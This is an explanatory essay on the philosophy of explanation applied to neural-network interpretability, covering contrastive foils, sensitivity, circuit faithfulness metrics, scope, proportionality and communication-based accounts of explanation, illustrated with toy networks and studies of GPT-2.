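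The simplest of the three methods is erasure, which blanks out an input token and measures how far the score of the output falls. Let q(t) be the model's score for the actual output t and q(f) its score for the foil f. The contrastive version gives an input token the value

[q(t) − q(t) without the token] − [q(f) − q(f) without the token].

A token's contrastive score is how much the output's lead over the foil shrinks when the token is removed. A token that supports both equally scores zero.

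The other two methods use gradients, which measure how quickly a score changes as the numbers representing an input token change slightly. One multiplies the gradient by those numbers, and the other adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In both, Yin and Neubig take the gradient of q(t) − q(f) instead of q(t). The second method measures a token's effect on this difference only if the foil's gradient is subtracted before the absolute values are added up. Suppose a token has the gradient (2, −1) for the output and (2, 3) for the foil. Subtracting first gives (0, −4), whose absolute values add up to 4. Adding up first gives 3 and 5, which differ by 2.

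Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong. They measured how high each method ranked the word that determines the correct form, on a scale where 1 means that it always comes first. For GPT-2, random scores gave 0.58. Adding a foil raised the result for erasure from 0.61 to 0.65, for one gradient method from 0.57 to 0.60, and for the other from 0.58 to 0.64. For another model, GPT-Neo, the result for erasure rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

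These gains are modest, and they don't show that the explanations are faithful. The test assumes that the model relies on the same word a grammarian would. Where GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability, and so perhaps relied on something else, neither version was clearly better. Yin and Neubig also report that contrastive explanations significantly improved people's predictions of which of two words GPT-2 would choose.

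Some methods assign importance to words in the prompt. Later work, such as the Dallas study, traces a model's answer through features inside the network, and the choice of output measure matters there too. Researchers who patch activations often measure the effect on the logit difference between an answer and its foil, which makes the contrast explicit.

Other methods use an implicit foil. One subtracts the average logit of many tokens from the logit of the actual output. The table applies this to the invented scores. Its average over the fifty state capitals assumes that the other 48 capitals have the same scores as Sacramento.

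| Austin compared with | Credit to the state component | Credit to the capital component |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 |
| Sacramento | 6 | 0 |
| Texas | 0 | 2 |
| The average of the three tokens | 2 | 0.67 |
| The average of the fifty state capitals | 5.88 | 0 |

An average over a real vocabulary mixes many questions, most of which nobody would ask, such as why the model said "Austin" rather than a comma. If the components add almost nothing to most tokens, the average is close to zero, and using it as the foil gives nearly the same result as using no foil.

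Explaining Austin's probability instead of its logit also introduces a foil. For small changes, the change in a token's log probability equals the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change in all the logits. Here Texas has a probability of 12 percent and Sacramento only 0.2 percent, so the comparison is mostly with Texas. If we strengthen each component by the same small percentage, the capital component has about 18 times as much effect on Austin's log probability as the state component, although the state component contributed more to Austin's raw logit.

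A method can also divide up the difference between a model's output on one input and its average output on a sample of others, as the widely used attribution tool SHAP does. In Miller's terms, this is a bi-factual question with many surrogates. If every prompt in the sample asks for a state capital, a component that supports capitals equally in all of them is assigned none of the difference.

### Contrast precision

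A question can also have a coarse or a fine contrast. *Dissecting explanatory power* suggests treating the fact and its foils as values of one variable, in the same space of alternatives. Contrast precision is how finely an explanation divides that space. For the Dallas prompt, we could divide the possible outputs into capitals and everything else. A finer division would separate Austin from the other capitals, and a still finer one would separate every token. With a finer division, an explanation has more alternatives to rule out.

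With the invented scores, the choice of contrast changes which components matter. Suppose we ask only why the model output a capital rather than something else. Without the state component, Austin and Sacramento would both score 4 and Texas would score 2, so a capital would still win. Without the capital component, Austin and Texas would tie at 6. The capital component therefore answers the question. It rules out Texas but leaves both cities possible, and it would leave fifty cities if the vocabulary included every state capital. To explain why the model output Austin in particular, we have to add the state component, which leaves Austin as the only answer.

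The finer explanation also fails more easily. Suppose we replace the state component with one for California, which adds 6 to Sacramento and to a new token, California, and nothing to Austin or Texas. The capital component adds 2 to California, as it does to Texas, so Sacramento now scores 10 and California 8. The capital component still makes the model output a capital, so the coarse explanation holds, but the explanation of Austin fails because it relied on the prompt being about Texas.

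We could also ask why Austin has a probability of 88 percent rather than another figure. If the capital component gave Austin 3.5 instead of 4, Austin would still beat Texas by 9.5 to 8, and the explanation of "Austin rather than Texas" would still hold, but Austin's probability would fall to 81 percent. An explanation of the exact figure has to include the exact size of every contribution, so almost any change in those contributions makes it false.

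An explanation that draws a finer contrast can still hold when the case changes. "The model names the capital of whichever state the state component stands for" singles out Austin in the original case and also survives the change to California. But it assumes more about the network, because the state component has to favour the right city for every state, whereas the coarse explanation only needs the capital component to favour capitals. Such a rule may also hold less well outside the cases that suggested it. In the experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, swaps needed a stronger injection of new features to change the answer when those features did not stand for a US state.

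Contrast precision differs from simulation precision, which is the share of a reader's predictions that match what the model does. A reader who knows only that the model names a capital can be right every time about whether the next answer will be a capital, while a reader who uses a finer explanation to predict the exact city may often be wrong.

### Objections to contrastive explanation

Some questions seem to have no foil. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that someone might wonder why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it wasn't red. An easy reply is that the foil is every other colour. Gijsbers therefore strengthens the objection by imagining someone who asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every suggested foil, including a blue flame and no flame at all. The only foil left is that there is no green flame here. But "why P rather than not P?" adds nothing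 to "why P?", so calling it a contrast looks like a trick to save the theory.

Gijsbers answers that this person is asking for everything that made a difference to there being a green flame here. A full explanation would contain the answers to all the contrastive questions about the flame, and an ordinary contrastive explanation is a fragment of that. On this view, people who think all explanation is contrastive and people who deny it disagree only about whether to reserve the word "explanation" for the fragments or for the whole. Gijsbers adds that nobody can give a full explanation of an event, because its causal history is too long and nobody knows all of it.

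That last point is less convincing for neural networks. Researchers can record every step of a run, which gives them a full explanation of the output except for how training produced the weights. They still need contrasts, because a complete record doesn't show which steps made the difference between two particular answers.

Ylikoski has another reply, which also covers people who are puzzled but have no alternative in mind. He treats contrast as a claim about what an explanation can explain, not about what the person asking was thinking. We can take any explanation of "Austin" and work out which foils it rules out, even if nobody mentioned them.

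A more practical worry is that researchers can choose a foil that favors their explanation. Someone who studies the state component can credit it with the whole difference between Austin and Sacramento, even though an equally correct comparison of Austin with Texas could give it no credit. Ylikoski replies that people's interests affect which question they ask, but not whether an answer to that question is adequate. The choice of question can still be biased, and a reader who sees only the Sacramento result could easily conclude that the state component explains the output in general.

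Researchers can guard against this by stating the foil and their reason for choosing it before they see the results. Ylikoski summarises several sources of foils that the philosopher Germund Hesslow described, and most of them apply to networks. We can compare an output with what usually happens in similar cases, what the same system did earlier, what a theory predicts, what the person asking expected, or what ought to have happened. The correct answer is an obvious foil for a wrong answer, and the model's second choice is a reasonable default for a right one because it came closest to being the output instead.

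Yin and Neubig used a rule of this sort to choose half of the word pairs for their experiment with people. They took the pairs that GPT-2 was most likely to confuse in ordinary text. For each pair, they measured the probability the model assigned to each word where the other was correct, and ranked the pairs by the smaller of the two values. The rule still reflects a decision about what to study, but it prevents researchers from picking pairs that make an explanation look good.

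The remaining objection is that explanations of different contrasts don't compete, so a standard based on contrast cannot rank them. That they don't compete is often an advantage. Suppose one team reports that the state component is responsible for "Austin" and another reports that the capital component is. They seem to disagree until each names its foil, which shows that they are explaining different contrasts and can both be right. Ylikoski thinks many apparent conflicts between explanations are of this kind. But some are not. Méloux and colleagues found rival accounts of the "exclusive or" network, and naming a foil does not reconcile those that attribute different algorithms to it.

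A fair comparison of two explanations must use the same fact, foils, inputs and measure of the output. It must also hold the same things constant, because a researcher who holds a component constant can't credit it with a difference in the output, while one who varies it can. The alternatives must also be divided in the same way. If one explanation covers why the model named a capital and another covers why it named "Austin", the first shouldn't be judged worse for failing to single out a city unless the question was about the city.

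Explanations written for different foils can still be compared on a shared set of foils. Suppose the set is Sacramento and Texas. An explanation that cites only the state component shows why the model didn't output Sacramento, and one that cites only the capital component shows why it didn't output Texas. An explanation that cites both components covers both foils, so it is better than either. The two partial explanations can't be ranked until someone says which foil matters more. A user who suspects that the model mixes up its states will care about Sacramento, while one who suspects that it stops after working out the state will care about Texas.

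## Sensitivity: how much can change before an explanation fails

When the state changed, the explanation of why a model named a capital still held, but the explanation of why it named Austin did not. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski use "non-sensitivity" for how far background conditions can change before an explanation stops holding. Background conditions are whatever an explanation relies on but leaves out. For example, "the output is on because a and b are on" leaves out c, and "the output is on because a is on" leaves out both b and c. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski value non-sensitivity because the same answer then stays correct for more what-if questions, a reason quoted in *Stability, breadth and guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2017).

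### What has to survive the change

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, begins with Suzy, who throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. If the rock hits the bottle, the bottle shatters, and if the rock had not hit it, the bottle would have stayed whole. To test how sensitive the connection between the throw and the shattering is, we change the circumstances and check whether both claims still hold. The bottle would still shatter if Suzy threw slightly later, if she and the bottle were both ten feet to the right, or if the air were somewhat warmer.

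Suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on the scratch, but it wouldn't if Billy were absent or had made no promise. Woodward thinks this is partly why the scratch seems an odd cause. The scratch makes more sense as a cause once someone describes the links in between, each of which is less sensitive than the whole chain.

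He also argues that people care more about whether the effect follows when the cause is present than about whether it is absent when the cause is absent. In the toy network, an explanation can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. The table shows the results of varying what each explanation of the run a=1, b=1, c=0 leaves out.

| Cited cause | Background | With the cause, is the output on? | Without it, is the output off? |
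|---|---|---|---|
| a and b are on | c off | yes | yes |
| a and b are on | c on | yes | no |
| a is on | b on, c off | yes | yes |
| a is on | b off, c off | no | yes |
| a is on | b on, c on | yes | no |
| a is on | b off, c on | yes | no |

When a and b are both on, the output is on whether or not c is on. When a is on, the output is on in three of the four combinations of b and c. So "a and b" is the less sensitive explanation by the test that Woodward thinks matters more. Both explanations fail the other test whenever c is on, because c alone keeps the output on.

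### An ordering that leaves many pairs unranked

The strict rule in *Dissecting explanatory power* ranks one explanation above another only if the first does better under some change in the background and worse under none. If we test only whether the output stays on while the cited cause is present, this rule ranks "a and b" above "a".

But a reader who uses an explanation to answer what-if questions also needs to know when the output will be off. "On when a and b are on" and "on when a is on" each predict the output correctly for five of the eight inputs. Splitting the inputs by c shows that they are right in different places:

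| Rule | Right with c off | Right with c on |
|---|---|---|
| On when a and b are on | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| On when a is on | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Each rule does better in one background, so the strict rule cannot rank them. Which is better depends on the backgrounds the reader will encounter. This is why their order reversed earlier when c went from usually off to usually on.

When c is on, the advantage of "on when a is on" is somewhat suspect, because the output is always on and a rule gains by predicting "on" more often. "Always on" would be right in all four cases. Someone who expects c to be on will make fewer mistakes by using "on when a is on", but they won't understand the network any better.

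Unranked pairs become more common as the number of backgrounds grows, because one explanation can't rank above another if it fails in even one background where the other holds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of two explanations holds in each background. One will rank strictly above the other about 11 percent of the time with ten backgrounds, and about 0.6 percent of the time with twenty. Real explanations don't fail at random, so the true figures will differ.

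Counting the background conditions under which a causal claim holds doesn't measure how sensitive it is, because anyone can invent as many irrelevant changes to those conditions as they like. Suzy's rock, for example, would have broken the bottle whatever the price of tea in China. Woodward therefore gives more weight to changes that are relevant or important and that don't depart too far from the actual situation.

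In Hitchcock and Woodward's view, an explanation is sensitive to its background because it leaves out a variable that matters. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for example, fails on Mars because it leaves out the planet's mass and radius. Newton's laws include both, so moving to Mars only changes the values of variables they already contain. Similarly, adding c to the toy network's rule "on when a and b are on" gives the full rule, which is right on all eight inputs, so there is no need to decide how to weigh c's two values. In a large network, however, researchers rarely know every variable they have left out, and a rule that included them all might be too long to use.

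### Two ways to make an explanation more stable

Woodward uses "stability" for the extent to which a generalisation still holds when background conditions change. Blanchard and colleagues argue that the term covers two merits, which they call breadth and guidance.

A generalisation is broader than another if it holds in all the same circumstances and some others. Pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) by causing thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot. Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis, so "thrombosis causes pulmonary embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes pulmonary embolisms".

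Guidance means stating the conditions under which a generalisation holds. Cholesterol comes in a low-density form, which raises the risk of heart disease, and a high-density form, which is largely harmless. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" is better than "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease" because readers can tell from it which cases to exclude. It isn't broader, since both generalisations hold in exactly the same cases.

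Blanchard and colleagues think that only guidance counts in an explanation's favor under Hitchcock and Woodward's account, while only breadth counts under Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's non-sensitivity. They add that none of Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's five dimensions seems to explain why the statement about low-density cholesterol is better.

The toy network suggests how a standard based on what-if questions could explain it. One explanation of the network is "on when a and b are on", and a longer one is "when c is off, the output is on when a and b are on, and off otherwise". Someone who relies on the longer version gets four input combinations right and makes no prediction about the other four, while someone who relies on the shorter version gets five right and three wrong. Counting correct answers favours the shorter version, although its only extra success is when all three inputs are on, where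 c would have turned the output on anyway. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, the longer version wins by four to two. The standard can therefore reward guidance only if it penalises wrong conclusions as well as counting correct ones.

An explanation can sometimes be made broad just by citing the last step before the output. "The output is on because h1 + h2 reached 1" holds whatever the inputs are, so it is almost useless to a reader who wants to know which inputs turn the output on. In the medical example, the statement about thrombosis suits someone trying to reduce embolisms in the whole population. Someone designing a test for pregnant women needs to know the circumstances in which pregnancy leads to an embolism, which the broader statement leaves out.

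Another easy way to gain breadth is to explain a vaguer fact. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and Mary, who has it, went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" fails where there is nowhere to jump or people can't afford it. "The gene causes risk-taking" holds much more widely, but it has less contrast precision because it doesn't show why Mary went bungee-jumping rather than driving recklessly.

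### Covering more networks

Hitchcock and Woodward distinguish an explanation's scope, which is the range of systems it applies to, from the range of conditions under which it holds in one system. They imagine two circuits of nerve cells, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, the other in a single species of snail. Generalisations about the widespread circuit have much greater scope. But the generalisations about both circuits could hold under exactly the same interventions, in which case neither would explain its own circuit's behaviour more deeply than the other.

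Wide scope can even go with extreme sensitivity. Hitchcock and Woodward's example is the faint microwave radiation left over from the big bang, which has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. According to current cosmology, this would not be true if the very early universe had been slightly different.

An explanation can hold for many networks only because they share training data. The image classifier that recognised a tench by the fingers holding it learned to do so from its training photographs. Other networks trained on the same photographs might well rely on fingers too, so the explanation "they recognise a tench by the fingers" could have wide scope. But if someone retrained the networks on pictures of fish in water instead, that explanation could fail for all of them. The more general explanation, that networks come to rely on whatever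 regularly accompanies the right label, covers more networks and still holds after the retraining.

An explanation of a network's behaviour can apply to more networks than an explanation of its internal parts. Consider a second toy network with a single hidden unit, k = max(0, a + b + 2c − 1), whose output is on when k is at least 1. It gives the same output as the original network for all eight inputs, so the rule "(a and b) or c" applies to both. But the statement that one hidden unit stands for "a and b" applies only to the original, because the second network's only hidden unit is also active when c alone is on.

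Training the same design twice from different random starting weights can likewise produce two networks that behave alike but whose parts play different roles. An explanation of one network's parts may then be no use for the other. For Hitchcock and Woodward, this would not make it a worse explanation of the first network, but it matters more to a researcher who hopes to reuse it on the next model. Blanchard and colleagues draw on psychologists who think that an important function of explanation is to give people information they can use in other situations, and for that purpose scope is valuable in itself.

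### Two other meanings of "sensitivity"

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems use the word "sensitivity" in two further ways, and neither is the opposite of non-sensitivity.

Sensitivity is also the name of an axiom for attribution methods, which assign credit to a model's inputs. If an input differs from a baseline (a reference input chosen for comparison) in only one variable, and the model gives different outputs for the two, the method must give that variable some credit. A method that uses only gradients can break this rule. In the toy run where all three inputs are off, turning c on would turn the output on, but a very small increase in c would change nothing, so the gradient is zero and c gets no credit. The axiom tests whether a method gives credit to a variable that the output depends on, not how widely that dependence holds.

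In its other use, sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when a researcher changes the input slightly and runs the explanation method again. A method that gave every input the same explanation would get a perfect score under the common view that smaller changes are better. A large change can also be correct. If the toy network's inputs could take values between 0 and 1, raising a from 0.49 to 0.51 while b is 0.5 would activate h1. With c off, the gradient of h1 + h2 with respect to a would jump from 0 to 1, because the network behaves differently on either side of the point where a equals b.

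This measure compares the explanations that a method produces for neighbouring inputs, whereas non-sensitivity concerns whether a single explanation remains true. The explanation "on when *a* and *b* are on, or *c* is on" remains true for all the inputs, even though a gradient method's score for *a* would vary between them.

### A circuit under different tests

An older experiment shows how much a test's result depends on what researchers change. In 2023, a team described a circuit in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test it, they ablated the rest of the model by replacing its activations with averages from similar prompts containing three different names. The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit lead for "Mary" over "John".

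Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method:

- Ablating the connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations with those from a single other prompt, instead of an average, lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components.
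- Ablating at every position in the text, instead of distinguishing between positions as the original test did, consistently lowered the score.
- Taking the average over more prompts raised it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, which means the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave scores below zero, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name. Scores even depended on whether averaging over prompts came before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 and 3. If we average first, both leads are 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 percent. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 50 and 300, which average 175.

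Some of this variation comes from how the circuit is tested rather than from the explanation itself. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny network whose algorithm they knew because a program had generated its weights. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the circuit doesn't seem to need the connection. Setting the activation to zero destroys the information about position, so under that test the circuit does need it. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to miss part of the correct answer because they replaced activations with ones from other inputs, while the answer key was based on setting them to zero. When Miller and colleagues used a key that matched, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

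The type of ablation helps determine which question an experiment answers. Replacing activations with zeros tests for everything the model needs to complete the sentence, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages from prompts with other names leaves that part in place and tests only how the model chooses the name. A circuit that does well on one test and badly on the other may be an answer to only one of the two questions.

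The differences between prompts are harder to excuse, because the circuit was supposed to explain the whole task and only the wording had changed. With the method held fixed, the circuit scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, as "John" does in the example, than when it came second. On a few prompts the score reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit's average score was good even though it did not behave like the model on many prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

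### Whether findings carry over to new inputs

GPT-2 is now a very old model, but the concern remains. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes findings that fail to generalise as a recurring problem in language model research. For example, researchers may train a simple classifier that accurately detects a concept from a model's activations, then find that pushing the activations in the direction the classifier uses does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

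They also mention circuits that are brittle when given different kinds of input, citing Miller and colleagues. This goes somewhat beyond Miller and colleagues' main experiments, which varied the ablation method and the prompts within one task. Those experiments show that a circuit can be unreliable even on the inputs researchers designed it for, but not how it would perform on very different ones.

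The meaning of a feature can depend on the data in a similar way. Joshi and colleagues consider texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. For example, all the film reviews might be positive and all the restaurant reviews negative. A feature that is active on the film reviews could then represent either praise or films, and more data of this kind would not show which. If researchers label it "praise", the label will seem right until they test it on a negative film review. Testing the label on held-out texts does not help if those texts have the same pattern.

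Some findings do carry over. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits to process the same prompt in three languages. But success on one set of inputs does not show how far a finding extends. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a researcher who changes a model's activations at one layer and finds that it refuses more requests. This supports the claim that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that it will work against new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the conditions under which they expect a conclusion to transfer, which amounts to asking for more guidance in Blanchard and colleagues' sense.

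### When less sensitive is not better

A reader concerned with safety may care most about the rare condition that makes an explanation fail. Suppose that c is on in only 1 percent of the toy network's runs, and that a and b are each on half the time, independently. The rule "on when a and b are on" predicts the output correctly in 99.25 percent of runs, and "on when c is on" does so in 75.25 percent. But all of the first rule's errors occur when c is on, and it is wrong in three quarters of those runs. Someone who wants to know what could turn the output on unexpectedly will learn more from the second rule, even though it is less accurate overall.

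Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar choice in medicine. A treatment usually works for patients with one variant of a gene. Among patients with another variant, some recover and others get worse, and no manageable description separates the two groups. "The treatment causes recovery" covers more of the recoveries than "Among patients with the first variant, the treatment causes recovery", but a doctor can rely on the narrower statement without harming anyone. Which statement is better depends on whether the doctor cares more about helping as many patients as possible or about avoiding harm.

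Knowing the mechanism helps people work out when it will fail, even when it doesn't lead to a broader generalisation. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a nerve cell that signals to another by releasing chemicals that bind to receptors on the second cell. Someone who knows this can work out that the signal will fail if a drug already occupies the receptors. Similarly, someone who knows which features a model uses to refuse a request can look for prompts that fail to activate them, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the model refuses harmful requests.

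Woodward gives priority to the effect occurring when the cause is present, but safety can also reverse this priority. An engineer who wants to prevent an output needs it to be absent whenever its cause is absent. Someone who read that the toy network's output was on because a and b were on might try to prevent it by keeping a off, which works only while c is off.

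## The reader's limits: which variables and how much detail

Suppose a network has 20 on/off inputs, and its output is on when the first two are both on or the third is on. The other 17 inputs make no difference. That rule is one explanation of the network. Another is a table listing the output for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 input combinations. The rule and the table give the same output for every possible input, so they rank equally under any standard based only on the answers an explanation contains.

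Readers can do far more with the rule than with the table. They can see at once from the rule that the seventh input never matters. To learn this from the table alone, they would have to compare 524,288 pairs of rows that differ only in the seventh input. At one pair per second, this would take six days without a break.

The rule differs from the table in cognitive salience, which is how easily a reader can grasp an explanation and reason with it. Saatsi points out that this depends on the reader's training, skills and limitations as well as on the explanation. He uses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a square peg with 1-inch sides won't go through a round hole 1 inch across. The geometrical explanation is that the peg's diagonal is about 1.4 inches. A description of every particle in the peg and the board would contain the same information about what a smaller peg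 would do, but nobody could find it there. Saatsi considers the geometrical explanation better because people can do more with it, not because it contains more truth. Knowles and Saatsi similarly hold that mathematics makes explanations more general only by making what-if information easier to use "for creatures like us".

### Scarlet, red, or something broader

Anyone who gives an explanation has to choose which variables to mention and how finely to divide their values. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet card and pecks. Most people think "because the card was red" explains this better than "because the card was scarlet", although both are true.

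Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, sets out Woodward's reason for this preference. It depends on what a reader contrasts with "scarlet":

- "Scarlet rather than any other colour" wrongly implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson card.
- A list of every shade, with the pigeon's response to each, is true but separates shades that make no difference to the pigeon.
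- "Scarlet rather than cyan" is true but leaves out every other colour.

These explanations lack what Woodward calls proportionality. A proportional explanation describes the cause in just enough detail to show when the effect would have been different.

Woodward later dropped the requirement that an explanation include no more detail than necessary. Other philosophers had pointed out that if X = 3 and X = 22 both make Y equal 6, "because X is 3" seems no worse than "because X is either 3 or 22". Without that requirement, the list of shades is as good as "red". Cognitive salience is still a reason to prefer "red", since one familiar word replaces a long list of shades. That reason doesn't apply to the numbers, because "either 3 or 22" is no easier to use than "3".

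The philosopher L. R. Franklin-Hall objected that proportionality favours explanations that are much too broad. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it or offers it food. Then "because it saw something red, or someone tickled it, or someone offered it food" covers more of the conditions for pecking than "because the card was red", but it seems a worse explanation. Philosophers call this the Goldilocks problem, because we want explanations that are neither too detailed nor too abstract.

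Blanchard's solution starts from Woodward's idea that an explanation should identify changes that would have altered the outcome. The table shows what a reader could conclude from each explanation alone, and every answer in it is correct.

| If this had happened instead | Scarlet rather than cyan | Red | Red, tickled or offered food |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card was crimson | no answer | peck | peck |
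| The card was cyan | no peck | no peck | no answer |
| The card was green | no answer | no peck | no answer |
| The card was green and someone tickled the pigeon | no answer | no answer | peck |

"Red" gives the one answer that "scarlet rather than cyan" gives, and two more. The broadest explanation gains an answer about tickling but loses two about colour, because its reader doesn't know whether someone was also tickling or feeding the pigeon. It also suggests that stopping the tickling might have prevented the peck, when nobody was tickling the pigeon. So Woodward can prefer "red" to "scarlet" without having to prefer the broadest explanation to "red".

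The cases differ because a card can't be both scarlet and crimson, but someone can show a pigeon a red card and tickle it at the same time. Blanchard's view amounts to merging alternatives that exclude each other and have the same result, while keeping factors separate if they can vary independently. His view applies only to explanations of single events. If the question is why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of all the causes is a good answer.

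Bradley (2020) has a different solution in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*. He divides an explanation into a statement of what happened and a general link between that and the outcome, and argues that more information improves both. Suppose Bob's cough annoys the conductor during a concert, and anyone else's cough would have done the same. The link should leave Bob out, because "if anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is more informative than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed". But the statement of what happened should include him, because "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed".

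In the same way, we could say that the pigeon pecks only when it sees red or when someone tickles it or offers it food, and that on this occasion it saw a scarlet card and nobody tickled it or offered it food. A reader could then answer every question in the table. But Bradley's principle doesn't tell us when to stop adding facts, since the weight of the card and the position of every feather are information too. He leaves open whether explanations have other virtues. Cognitive salience could be one, and it would limit how many facts are worth stating.

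### Feature descriptions and lists of activations

Explaining a network's output with a list of activations is much like saying that a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecked at an object because it was scarlet. Suppose someone asks why a model answered "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and is given the activations of all 4,000 units in one layer. If they take this to mean that the model needed those exact values, they will wrongly expect the smallest change to alter the answer. A table showing the answer for every combination of values would avoid this mistake, but it would have 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ rows even if each unit had only two possible values. Comparing the activations with those from the same prompt about Oakland shows only that one other set of values leads to "Sacramento".

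The explanation "because the features for Texas were active" is closer to "red". It covers many patterns of activation, and if the label is right, the reader can work out that naming another city in Texas would probably have led to the same answer.

Units that respond to several unrelated things raise Franklin-Hall's problem. Suppose a unit is active whenever a text mentions Texas or contains a recipe. Listing both triggers describes the unit well, just as a list of causes is a good answer to why pigeons peck in general. But "the model answered 'Austin' because the text mentioned Texas or contained a recipe" is a poor explanation of one output. The prompt contained no recipe, yet a reader might think that removing one would have changed the answer. Researchers therefore need a broad description to catalogue a unit and a specific one to explain what it did on a given prompt.

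It's harder to tell which alternatives exclude each other in text than with colours. A prompt can mention both Dallas and Houston, so "a city in Texas" seems to merge things that can vary independently, like tickling and food. Blanchard discusses a similar worry about the pigeon, which might have seen a red tile or a red shirt when both were possibly in the room. He replies that "a red stimulus" refers to the particular object the pigeon saw. Similarly, "a city in Texas" can refer to the city named at a particular place in the prompt, where only one name fits at a time.

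Even the toy network's full rule can be too broad. "The output is on because '(a and b) or c' is true" fits five inputs, so a reader who doesn't know which one occurred can't tell whether turning a off would have turned the output off. If the reader knows that a and b were on and c was off, they can work out that it would have. Whether an explanation is specific enough therefore depends partly on what its reader already knows.

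### Explanation as conversation

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) builds the reader's knowledge into a formal theory. In the theory, a speaker answers a listener who has asked why something happened. The listener considers several situations possible and gives each a probability. Each situation specifies what happened and what depends on what.

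In their main example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, and Bob asks why. She says, "I was just in Rome!" In their model, Alice has a tan if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she went to a tanning salon. This is "(a and b) or c", the same function that the toy network computes. Bob knows the rule and can see the tan, so he has five situations to consider.

Harding and colleagues treat "because I was in Rome" as true only in situations where being in Rome actually contributed to the tan. A literal listener rules out every other situation and keeps the relative probabilities of those that remain. The table shows what Bob would believe after hearing the explanation if he started out thinking all five situations were equally likely. For comparison, it also shows what he would believe if he heard that Alice was in Rome but not that this was why she was tanned.

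| In Rome | Sunny there | Salon | Before | Told only that she was in Rome | Told that Rome is why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Bob starts with a probability of 3/5 that it was sunny in Rome. Learning only that Alice went there raises this to 2/3, but the explanation raises it to 1, because the trip couldn't have given her a tan without sun.

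The speaker anticipates this update and chooses what to say accordingly. Suppose the listener has a decision to make, and let U(m, w) be the reward the speaker expects a literal listener to get after hearing message m if the true situation is w. The probability that the speaker chooses m is then proportional to

exp(β × [U(m, w) − cost(m)]),

where the cost covers the effort of producing and understanding the message, and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. A more sophisticated listener also asks why the speaker chose this message rather than another. Harding and colleagues measure the goodness of an explanation by how much it increases this listener's reward, compared with what they would have got without it.

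### What a definition should leave out

An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also depends on what the listener knows, but it sets stricter conditions. Whenever the cited facts hold in a situation the listener considers possible, they must be a cause of the outcome there. They must be minimal, so that no part of them meets this condition alone. They must also be new to the listener.

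Alice's answer fails the condition about causes. For all Bob knows, she went to Rome, found it cloudy and visited a tanning salon, in which case Rome didn't cause the tan. Halpern and Pearl would call her answer a partial explanation and require her to add that it was sunny. Harding and colleagues object that this requirement prevents an explanation from settling the listener's uncertainty about the causes, which is one of its main purposes.

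One argument against minimality uses an example of stolen milk. Two of Bob's roommates, Charlie and Dana, each drank enough of his milk for him to notice, and Bob wants to confront whoever did it. "Charlie and Dana both drank it" is the most useful answer, but Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes it because either name alone would qualify as an explanation.

With the rewards that Harding and colleagues assign, and equal probabilities for the three possibilities, a literal listener who hears only "Charlie" is undecided between confronting Charlie and confronting both. The average reward is 0.5, compared with 1 after hearing both names, so the longer answer is worth giving if the penalty for its extra length is less than 0.5. On this account, short explanations are often better because words take effort, not because an explanation has to be minimal.

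The same reasoning favours the fuller explanation of the toy network when all three inputs are on. An engineer who hears only "because c is on" might turn c off and find that the output stays on.

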